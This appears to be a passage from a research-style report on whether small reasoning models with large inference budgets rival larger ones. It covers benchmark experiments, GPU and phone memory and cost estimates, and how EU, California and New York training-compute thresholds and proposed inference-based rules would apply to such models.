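Sadhukhan and colleagues tested the models, all of which could reason at length, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. In the first experiment each model wrote one trace, and they varied its maximum length. For the same resource use, the 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models, even at accuracies below 40%. The 0.6B model was the best choice only where accuracy was negligible. Reasoning beyond 10,000 tokens justified the extra resources only for the 14B and 32B models. Choosing models by this measure of resource use instead of by FLOP reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

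The second experiment varied the number of attempts, each up to 32,768 tokens long. Again, a 14B model with fewer attempts was more efficient than a smaller one with many. The pattern was similar on AIME 2025 and on 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The researchers measured coverage, and having to select one answer from the attempts would probably hurt the small models more, since a smaller share of their attempts is correct.

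The threshold depends on a model's cache size as well as its parameter count. Among DeepSeek's distilled models, the best size was 7B. That model needs 1.75 GB of cache for a 32,000-token trace, while Qwen3-8B needs 4.5 GB and DeepSeek's 14B model needs 6 GB. So a small model with a small cache can be a good choice for long reasoning, and two models of the same size can differ widely in how much memory they need.

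The result also depends on processing texts in large batches, as cloud providers can. When a person runs a single text on one graphics card, the chip has to read all the weights for every token. Over a 32,768-token trace, it reads about 22 times as much memory per token for the 32B model as for the 0.6B model, compared with about twice as much in large batches. Sadhukhan and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models may be the better choice on local machines.

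Sparse attention changes the result even in a data centre. The model reads only a fixed number of cache entries for each new token, so the total amount of reading grows in proportion to length instead of with its square. The researchers tested a practical version that averages the keys in each block of the cache and reads only the blocks that look most relevant. It matched the accuracy of ordinary attention with up to 8.6 times fewer resources. In an idealised version, which assumes that finding the most relevant entries takes no computation, the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models became good choices over a wider range of budgets.

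Block-sparse attention increased tokens per second by a factor of 11 to 26 on Nvidia's H200 chips, with the largest gain for the 0.6B model. The researchers estimated these speeds from measurements of single layers because they had not built a complete serving system. Sparse attention reduces memory use less than it reduces time, because the full cache still has to be stored.

### What fits on a 24 GB card

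On a consumer graphics card, the first limit is memory. A 24 GB card can hold Qwen3-0.6B (1.2 GB) and six traces of 32,000 tokens (3.5 GB each), which take up 22.2 GB in total. A seventh trace would not fit, so majority votes over 16 or 32 long traces, which are common in research, would have to run in several rounds.

Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Bits Are Equal*, list the memory that larger Qwen3 models need at different levels of compression. From their figures, the card has room for this many 30,000-token traces, before allowing for the memory that the serving software itself needs:

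| Model | Weights | Cache per trace | Traces that fit in 24 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 8-bit | 4.2 GB | 4.1 GB | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8-bit | 8.9 GB | 4.1 GB | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B, 4-bit | 9.3 GB | 4.6 GB | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B, 8-bit | 15.5 GB | 4.6 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B, 4-bit | 18.0 GB | 7.3 GB | 0 |

The 32B model fits only if its traces are shorter. At 18,000 tokens the cache takes up 4.4 GB, for a total of 22.4 GB.

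Kim and colleagues tested over 1,700 combinations of model size, compression, trace length and number of votes to find the best use of limited memory. On AIME 2025, a larger model was a better use of memory than longer traces until the weights reached about 4.2 GB, the size of the 4B model at 8 bits. For example, the 1.7B model with 6,000 tokens beat the 0.6B model with 18,000 in about the same memory. Above 4.2 GB, longer traces were the better use, and majority voting also became worthwhile.

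This threshold is much lower than 14B because it concerns how much memory a user needs, while *Kinetics* concerns how much memory the chip has to read. Both results are evidence against adding long traces to the smallest models. However, Kim and colleagues lengthened traces by budget forcing, so a small model trained to write longer traces might do better.

Compression also affects which model makes the best use of memory. In mathematics, the 8B model at 8 bits beat the 14B model at 4 bits, and the 4-bit 32B model was never the best use of the memory it needed. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, 4-bit weights were usually the better choice, perhaps because a larger compressed model still holds more facts. Dropping the less useful parts of the cache as the trace grows also saves memory, and the 4B model kept nearly all its accuracy with room for only 8,000 tokens in the cache.

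Search with a scoring model requires running two models on the same GPU. In *Democratizing Agentic AI with Fast Test-Time Scaling on the Edge*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran generators and scorers with 1.5B and 7B parameters on one 24 GB RTX 4090. With ordinary software, an answer took about 200 seconds, nearly twice as long as from a large cloud model. Much of the GPU sat idle in each round while the longest branch finished.

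Their system uses this idle time to start on the next step of promising branches. It also gives most of the cache memory to the generator, since the scorer reaches 80% of its top speed with less than 1 GB. Together with better reuse of shared text, these changes cut waiting time by 38% to 68%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a small local model can match large cloud models in accuracy and speed, but they matched the accuracy of o1-preview, a 2024 model, and the speed of different models, GPT-5 and o3-pro.

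### An 8B and a 70B model with the same methods

Many of the successes of small models came against a large model that answered only once. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, gave the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 the same four methods for using extra inference:

- majority vote
- repeated revision
- debate, in which several copies of the model read each other's answers and revise their own
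- mixture-of-agents, in which several copies write answers, further copies combine them over several rounds, and a last one writes the final answer

The test was 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers a wide range of academic subjects.

| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8B, every setup tested | below 53% |
| 70B, one answer | 64.3% |
| 70B, majority vote | 68.7% |
| 70B, debate | 70.0% |
| 70B, mixture-of-agents | 71.4% |

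The largest 8B setups used more compute than a single 70B answer and still scored over 11 points lower. At equal compute, the best 8B setup was about 13 points behind. The 70B model improved to 71.4%, but this took about 20 times the compute of one answer.

In mixture-of-agents, the larger model mattered more for writing and combining the answers than for the last step, where it could not recover what smaller models had missed. The system scored 69.6% when 70B models wrote and combined the answers and an 8B model did only the last step. It scored 52.9% when 8B models wrote and combined the answers and a 70B model did the last step.

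Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time from arithmetic and reading weights, but left out the KV cache. Including it would probably make the 8B model look worse, because its cache is larger relative to its size. But other choices may have hurt the 8B model. Both models ran at 4 bits, which may damage the smaller one more, and neither was trained to reason at length. MMLU-Pro also tests knowledge, which extra attempts cannot supply. The result is therefore strong evidence about broad academic questions, but weaker about contest mathematics.

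### Waiting times, batteries and heat

More hardware does little to speed up a single long trace, because each token depends on the one before. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, ran reasoning models of 1.5B, 7B and 14B on MATH-500 with one, two or four data-centre GPUs. Splitting the 14B model across four GPUs made it only 1.7 times faster on average, so each token took about 2.4 times as much GPU time. The 1.5B model became slower, because the GPUs spent more time waiting for each other than they saved by splitting the work. Accuracy also levelled off as the models took longer to answer. Extra GPUs can still save time by running separate attempts in parallel.

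Phones are much slower. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, had four devices write one long essay after another with Qwen2.5-1.5B, compressed to 4 bits. At the speeds that the devices could sustain, a 30,000-token trace would take:

| Device | Tokens per second | Time for 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an RTX 4050, on battery | 132 | 4 minutes |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 24 | 21 minutes |
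| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | 10 | 48 minutes |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H AI chip | 7 | 72 minutes |

Real traces would take longer, because the test limited the context to 2,048 tokens and a growing cache slows the model down. The iPhone began at 40 tokens per second but lost about 40% of its speed as it heated up. At the drain rates measured in the test, one trace would use about 9% of the iPhone's charge and 16% of the Samsung's, even though the Samsung's screen was off. The laptop's GPU would use about 2.5 watt-hours.

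Heat can force a phone to stop generating text well before its battery runs out. In *EnerInfer* (2026), a mobile device running a 1.5B model at full speed reached its temperature limit after 40 seconds and 690 tokens. A slower, more efficient setting allowed 1,784 tokens over 165 seconds. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) suggests that phones switch to a smaller model or write shorter answers as they heat up, which would rule out long reasoning.

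Several short attempts suit a phone better than one long one. The AI processor in many Android phones multiplies blocks of 32 rows at a time, and generating a single answer fills only one row. Hao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones*, used the empty rows for parallel attempts. With eight attempts and a scoring model, Qwen2.5-1.5B was about as accurate on school and competition mathematics as the 3B version was with one attempt. Generating the eight attempts took less energy than generating the 3B model's single answer, and the 1.5B model needed 1.3 GB of memory instead of 2.4 GB. These figures cover only generating the answers, not scoring them. The scorer was another 1.5B model, which would use up most of the memory saving if it ran on the same phone.

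### The price of 1,000 problems

Buying a graphics card to get started has become expensive. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that prices had risen 35% in three months, and Bendle's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026) names the rising cost of video memory as a cause. The 32 GB RTX 5090 sells for $5,000 or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*.

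Suppose someone on a small budget wants to solve 1,000 competition mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B at 8 bits, writing 30,000 tokens per trace. An RTX 5090 can hold six traces at once. It reads about 18 GB on average to add one token to each of the six, and it can read at most 1,800 GB per second. At half that speed, the six traces take ten minutes. Half speed is a cautious assumption, since the 14B model that Kim and colleagues timed on an A100 ran at about 60% of the chip's maximum.

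With six traces for every problem, the job takes a week and uses about 95 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs $19 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A rented H800 reads memory almost twice as fast and can hold twelve traces at once, so it needs about 77 hours. The Weibo team valued its H800s at $2 an hour in November 2025. The prices for the two hosted models come from the SELF-POT experiment.

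| Way of solving 1,000 problems | One attempt each | Several attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B on an RTX 5090, electricity only | $3 | $19 (six attempts) |
| Qwen3-4B on a rented H800 | $25 | $150 (six attempts) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, hosted, off-peak | $24 | $72 (three attempts) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hosted | $103 | – |

Renting a chip to run the small model costs about as much as paying for Flash if the model makes one attempt per problem, and more than paying for Opus if it makes six. Extra inference on a rented chip therefore removes the small model's price advantage. The estimate is rough, because many traces end before 30,000 tokens and rental prices may have changed since 2025, but rent would have to fall to about $1.35 an hour for six attempts to cost no more than Opus.

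A user who already owns the card pays by far the least. Someone who has to buy it saves about two cents per problem compared with Flash, at one attempt each, and would need to run some 240,000 problems to recover the card's price, which would take about nine months of running day and night. A hosted model is therefore the cheapest way to begin, and buying a card makes sense only for someone with a steady supply of work.

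A better small model changes the comparison more than extra attempts do. VibeThinker-3B stores a quarter as much cache per token as Qwen3-4B. By the same method, a 60,000-token trace for each of the 1,000 problems would cost about $25 on the rented chip, roughly the same as Flash, and the model scores well on competition mathematics with only one attempt. Claim-level scaling, which uses 32 traces per problem, would raise the cost above $800 for a small gain in accuracy.

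### When the small model is still the better choice

Price matters less when the large model is not available. A laptop or phone may not have enough memory for it, and splitting the work between graphics memory and ordinary memory makes each token much slower to generate. On such a machine, the user can either accept the small model's first answer or let it make more attempts or reason for longer. The extra inference may take minutes and still be worthwhile, particularly if a test suite or proof checker can identify the correct attempt.

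Chen and colleagues cite privacy and unreliable connections as reasons to run models locally. A hospital or law firm that cannot send records to an outside company may accept lower accuracy or a longer wait. But if it can afford its own server, it can run a large open model there with the same privacy, so privacy is more a reason to run models locally than to use small ones.

A provider can also refuse customers because of their country, payment method or intended task. Those customers can still download an open model, and nobody can later withdraw the copy. If they can rent chips, they aren't limited to a small model. DeepSeek V3.2 takes up about 670 GB at 8 bits per weight, which fits on nine 80 GB chips. At $2 an hour each, the chips cost $18 an hour in total, and keeping them busy would lower the price per answer. Customers who can't rent chips have to use a model that fits on their own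 hardware, and extra inference is then one of the few ways left to get better answers.

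## Training-compute thresholds in law and proposals to cover inference

Under the main AI laws, in the European Union, California and New York, which models need the closest oversight depends mostly on how many FLOP went into training. A 3B reasoning model is far below the thresholds, even if someone downloads it and lets it reason for hours at home, because the laws do not count inference run by users. Several researchers argue that this lets capable models escape oversight. They are right that the laws omit this inference, but the small models that have come closest to matching large ones also owe much of their success to training on a large model's output, which adds little to their training compute.

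### What counts in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of those with "systemic risk". These providers must test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept that figure (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

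A lower threshold helps decide which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The rules may not apply to a model above the threshold if it does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and they can cover a model below it that is unusually capable.

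For the 10²⁵ threshold, a provider has to add up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training any existing weights built into the model | Training a reward model or other auxiliary model |
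| | Evaluations and safety tests |
| | Experiments that only taught the researchers something |

Compute spent on discarded data also counts, so if a developer generates 100 solutions and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. The guidelines do not name reinforcement learning, but it changes the model's parameters, and the Commission wants to include all compute that directly contributes to such changes. The compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning should also count towards the 10²⁵ threshold, because those answers contribute to the model's capabilities. It may not count towards the 10²³ threshold, because the guidelines limit that total to compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

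The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the leading models improve. It would be hard to apply to a 3B model that equals a large one on contest mathematics but trails it on science questions.

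The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information or access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with technical talks.

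So far, people have pushed to change the threshold because it catches too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and that experts and governments wanted an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would leave small models even further below it.

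### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Inference by users does not count toward the total, but it is less clear than in the EU whether generating synthetic data does, because the definition does not mention it.

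Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the law's main duties, including publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports and reporting critical safety incidents. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers only models above the threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, one such risk is that a covered model helps to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. The same harm from a small model with a huge inference budget would fall outside the definition.

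Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, and the amended law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The final version uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* adds that the $500 million revenue test now also determines which developers count as large.

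Another provision of the original law could have applied to smaller models. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes it as covering models with capabilities similar to a larger model's and compute costs above $5 million, which might have included some distilled models. California's definition has no such provision, so the amendment appears to have removed it. VibeThinker-3B would have fallen below the $5 million threshold anyway, since training it and its base model would cost roughly $600,000 at rental prices.

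### Where a 3B reasoning model falls

Training the base model for VibeThinker-3B took about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Weibo has not published the compute for its own training of the 3B model, but if it used ten times the maximum possible for the 1.5B version, the total would still be only 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The table uses 4.2 × 10²³. The last two rows come from an international agreement proposed by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Ruiloba Portilla describes the proposal.

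| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | A 3B model at 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | In force | 4 times above |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | In force | 24 times below |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | In force | 240 times below |
| New York, frontier model | 10²⁶ | From 1 January 2027 | 240 times below |
| MIRI, approval and oversight | 10²² | Proposal | 42 times above |
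| MIRI, ban on training | 10²⁴ | Proposal | 2.4 times below |

Only the lowest EU threshold currently applies to such a model, and it brings few duties. If the provider releases the weights under a free and open licence, its main duties are to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It does not have to test for dangerous capabilities.

Training on more text would hardly change this. By the 6ND rule, a 3B model would need about 560 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 15 times as many as any small model among the Commission's examples was trained on.

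Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data would not put the 3B model over the threshold either. Suppose a teacher model with 37 billion active parameters generates 100 million private reasoning traces of 60,000 tokens each, and the developer keeps the best million. By the 2N rule, generating all 100 million takes 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP. This roughly doubles the 3B model's total, which is still below 10²⁴ FLOP.

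A team that adapts someone else's model may not count as its provider. The European Commission's guidelines suggest it becomes one if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a 1.5B model trained on 18 trillion tokens, one of the Commission's examples, a third is about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. Weibo used at most 1.4 × 10²² FLOP to train VibeThinker-1.5B. By this criterion, a team could turn an ordinary small model into a strong reasoner and have no obligations under these rules.

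### How inference could undermine a threshold

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes the best-known case that inference weakens these laws. The argument in Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, comes down to five premises:

1. The laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability.
2. More inference makes a model with fixed weights more capable.
3. The gain can lift a model from below a threshold to the level of models above it.
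4. Someone who wants that capability can pay for the inference.
5. The laws do not count that inference.

If all five hold, a model that nobody had to report or test can provide the capabilities that a threshold was meant to catch.

The premises about the law are correct, except on the Commission's power to designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP. Experiments on mathematics, programming and formal proof support the claim that extra inference raises capability. But it helps much less when a task needs facts the model never stored, or when there is no reliable way to recognise a right answer.

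The size of the gain is more doubtful. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Each of the four tenfold increases in inference would have to be worth 5.6 times as much training compute. That rate is plausible, since Ord puts the usual value between three and ten, but it is difficult to sustain because gains, he writes, often level off after a few tenfold increases. Going beyond that takes substantial research and engineering, which is easier for a large company than for someone working alone with a small model.

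*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, accepts Ord's argument and adds two problems. Safety tests at one inference budget can miss what the same model does with a larger one. Auditors also often cannot see a closed model's reasoning, and the reasoning they can see may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The abstract extends the criticism to AI companies' own safety policies, arguing that they also assume training determines capability.

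Caparelli Piochi argues that agents make all of this worse because one task can involve hundreds of calls to a model, and the combined inference can far exceed the compute used in training. Total inference across all of a popular model's users can be that large, but inference for one task cannot. If VibeThinker-3B made 500 calls of 60,000 tokens each, it would use about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a millionth of its training compute.

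### DeepSeek-R1 as an example

Caparelli Piochi's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. That is just over a third of the EU's presumption threshold, so a training-compute threshold can miss one of the leading models of its time.

R1, however, is a large model, with 671 billion parameters. Its training compute is fairly low for its size partly because it uses only about 37 billion parameters per token. A 671B model that used all its parameters would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP after 2.5 trillion training tokens. R1 therefore stayed below the threshold partly because of its design, regardless of how much inference compute added to its performance.

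The example also doesn't separate inference from training. R1 writes long reasoning traces, but it learned to do so through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model writes long traces too, but it scored far below VibeThinker-1.5B, which had the same base model and better training. A fair test of the argument would compare one set of weights at several inference budgets. Caparelli Piochi does cite the finding by Snell and colleagues that a model can beat one 14 times larger, but the smaller model did so mainly on easier questions, and the larger model answered only once.

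VibeThinker-3B and the 4B theorem prover are closer to the case that raises concern about small models. Both learned partly from the output of much larger models. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that this kind of distillation lets a student inherit a teacher's capability without extra inference, and leaves it to a separate rule requiring developers to disclose the sources of their training data. Such a rule could be hard to follow. Weibo's team, for example, took some of its traces from open datasets online and could not say for certain which models had written them.

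### Many users or a few tasks

High inference costs can also reduce risk. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times the usual inference to perform well, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of it. Stealing its weights becomes less attractive because the thief still has to pay for the inference. For the same reason, open weights become less useful to ordinary users, and releasing them raises less concern about spreading capabilities widely.

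None of this stops someone who needs a good result only a few times. Ord's example is a person seeking information that would help them acquire chemical or biological weapons. They could use 100,000 times the normal inference compute on a handful of questions, so a weaker model might be enough. Ord therefore expects some risks of misuse to grow even as stolen and open weights matter less overall.

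How much a small model would help depends on the task. Ord's example relies heavily on specialist knowledge, and the person asking might not be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Caparelli Piochi describes an agent that looks for weaknesses in computer systems. This is closer to the conditions where repeated attempts work, because the agent can look up known flaws and test whether an attack succeeds. But an attempt can change the system or alert its owner, so the attempts are not all independent.

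High costs may also prevent wide use only briefly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index falls by a factor of 73 a year, or 27 if an extreme case is excluded. At those rates, a capability that costs 100 times too much for ordinary use becomes affordable in 13 to 17 months. By then, most of its users would be running a newer model, which may or may not be above a threshold.

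### The case for keeping thresholds

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by Heim and Koessler that Ord cites, defends thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely. Defenders do not claim that training compute measures danger exactly. A filter has to be easy to apply, and a provider can estimate training compute before training starts. The AI Act requires notice within two weeks once the provider knows that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, when nobody can yet know how much inference users will add.

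Large models also gain from inference. Ruiloba Portilla compared released models on four benchmarks and found that those with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. If that holds generally, a threshold still identifies the models that can perform best, because an actor with a large inference budget would do better with a large model. Ord agrees that the most capable models will probably still be those with the most compute, and does not propose abandoning thresholds.

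Whether bigger inference budgets widen the gap between small and large models depends on how hard the task is. With 50 attempts at simple Python tasks, models from 3B to 32B reached almost the same coverage. On formal proofs, the 671B DeepSeek prover's lead over the 7B version doubled as attempts increased. Ruiloba Portilla found the same pattern in OpenAI's two open models, where the larger one gained more per token on harder benchmarks. Tasks dangerous enough to worry a regulator are more likely to be hard, which is a point in favour of training-compute thresholds.

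Ruiloba Portilla's data covers single runs with different token budgets, but not repeated sampling with a checker, the method behind many of the small models' successes. The benchmarks are mostly in science and mathematics, and the training-compute figures for most closed models are estimates. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as a fellow in a MIRI programme, and it does not necessarily represent MIRI's view.

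The number of tokens that models can use before their scores stop rising has also tended to grow. The only significant exception among the four benchmarks was a test of reasoning over long texts. The score gained per token showed no consistent trend. A threshold that separates models well today could therefore do so less well later, even if developers train with the same amount of compute.

Training-compute thresholds can miss dangerous models even if they correctly identify the most capable ones. A regulator may care less about which model is most capable than about whether a freely available one is capable enough to do harm, and a small model can reach that level while larger ones stay well ahead of it.

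### Adding inference to the count

The simplest remedy would be to count inference as well as training. But if the law added up all inference by all users, the total would measure how widely a model is used. VibeThinker-3B uses about 2.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write 32 long solutions to a problem, so users would have to solve about 350 million problems that way to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A service with millions of customers could reach that total through homework help alone, but a single user working on one dangerous project never would.

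Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, for models whose later training prepares them for heavy inference. This would have covered R1, but it would not cover a 3B model pretrained with 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Ord also warns that the lower threshold would make the rules more complicated and make it less clear which models they cover.

Large developers could comply easily, since they know how they trained their models. But a developer could avoid the rule by releasing a model without the final training and letting others add it. That training can take very little compute. Muennighoff and colleagues taught a 32B model to reason at length with 1,000 examples and about seven chip-hours.

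Lowering the threshold further would bring in small models, but also almost everything else. Seven of the eight small models in the European Commission's examples took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, including one with only 600 million parameters. If regulators had to examine every model of that kind, the threshold would no longer work as a filter.

### Declaring an inference budget

Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the longest reasoning that a user can request in one call. Auditors could check the declaration against signed technical specifications and logs. A company that hosts its own model could do this fairly easily, because its servers already enforce a limit on every call.

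A limit per call does little to limit a customer's total compute, however, because majority vote, best-of-N and claim-level scaling all spread their attempts over separate calls. A customer who wants 10,000 attempts can make 10,000 calls, each within the declared budget, and divide them among several accounts or companies. To notice this, a provider would have to track each customer's use over time, and requiring that would be much more intrusive than requiring a declaration.

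For open weights, Caparelli Piochi would have developers state the budget in the model card, the document that comes with a released model. A developer can comply by stating a number, but that number does not bind anyone who downloads the model. The weights are a file of parameters with no built-in limit on how often or how long they can be run. The user's own software controls when the model stops. It can use budget forcing to keep the model reasoning past its normal end, or run the model in a loop to generate as many answers as the user is willing to wait for.

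Nobody is also in a position to check how much inference a private computer runs. Unlike a hosted service, which keeps logs, a home computer can run the model without logs or an internet connection. The developer cannot see the inference or withdraw the copy. A law could forbid users to exceed an inference budget, but the police would have to find out how much a private computer had used. Caparelli Piochi's proposal to log reasoning traces in high-risk applications has the same limit. It could work in a bank or a hospital that has to answer to auditors, but a person who intends harm would not keep the log.

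### Watching the companies that rent out chips

Governments could instead oversee the companies that sell computing power, for example by requiring them to identify large customers. This works best for training, which needs many chips close together. Inference can run in many places at once, so Ord expects customer checks, monitoring of data centres and export controls on chips to become less effective as more compute goes into inference.

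Small models make the problem harder. Generating 10,000 traces of 60,000 tokens each with VibeThinker-3B would take about 125 hours on one chip and cost about $250 at the rental price used earlier. No provider could distinguish a customer of that size from its ordinary ones, and someone who already owns a suitable graphics card would not need a provider.

Oversight of this kind could still reach an actor who wants to run a large open model heavily. One copy of DeepSeek V3.2 needs about nine data-centre chips, so an order for enough chips to run thousands of copies for weeks would be conspicuous. But someone with only a few tasks may need just nine chips for a few days, which would not stand out.

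### Testing at several budgets

Developers can also test a model with much more inference than an ordinary user would give it. Caparelli Piochi wants tests for dangerous capabilities to use the largest inference budget available in deployment. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how providers of the most advanced models can meet their duties. According to Ord, it already requires these providers to take inference compute into account. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed it.

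A small test can miss a rare success. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing only failures. Someone who makes 2,300 attempts has a 90% chance of at least one success, although they still have to recognise it. Evaluators can reduce this problem by measuring the success rate at several compute budgets and extrapolating to larger ones. The estimate becomes less certain further beyond the measured range, and it doesn't account for search methods that nobody has invented yet.

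When a model's weights are open, no provider sets a maximum inference budget, so the evaluator has to choose one. A sensible choice would depend on what an attacker could afford, which for a 3B model is tens of thousands of attempts. Small models are cheap to test at that scale. Large models cost more to test, but the companies that make them also have more resources.

One advantage of testing over declarations and logs is that it happens before anyone can download the weights, so a developer that finds a serious problem can still hold the model back. But a careless developer could test with too small a budget or stop once the results looked good, so an outside evaluator would have to choose the budget or repeat the tests.

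Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on measured capabilities and less on compute, and notes that the AI Act would allow this while SB 53 would not. The Commission could then designate a small model as having systemic risk if it performed dangerously well with a large inference budget. But the Commission would first need evidence, and no one has to produce it for a 3B model because the Act's duty to test applies at present only to models with systemic risk.
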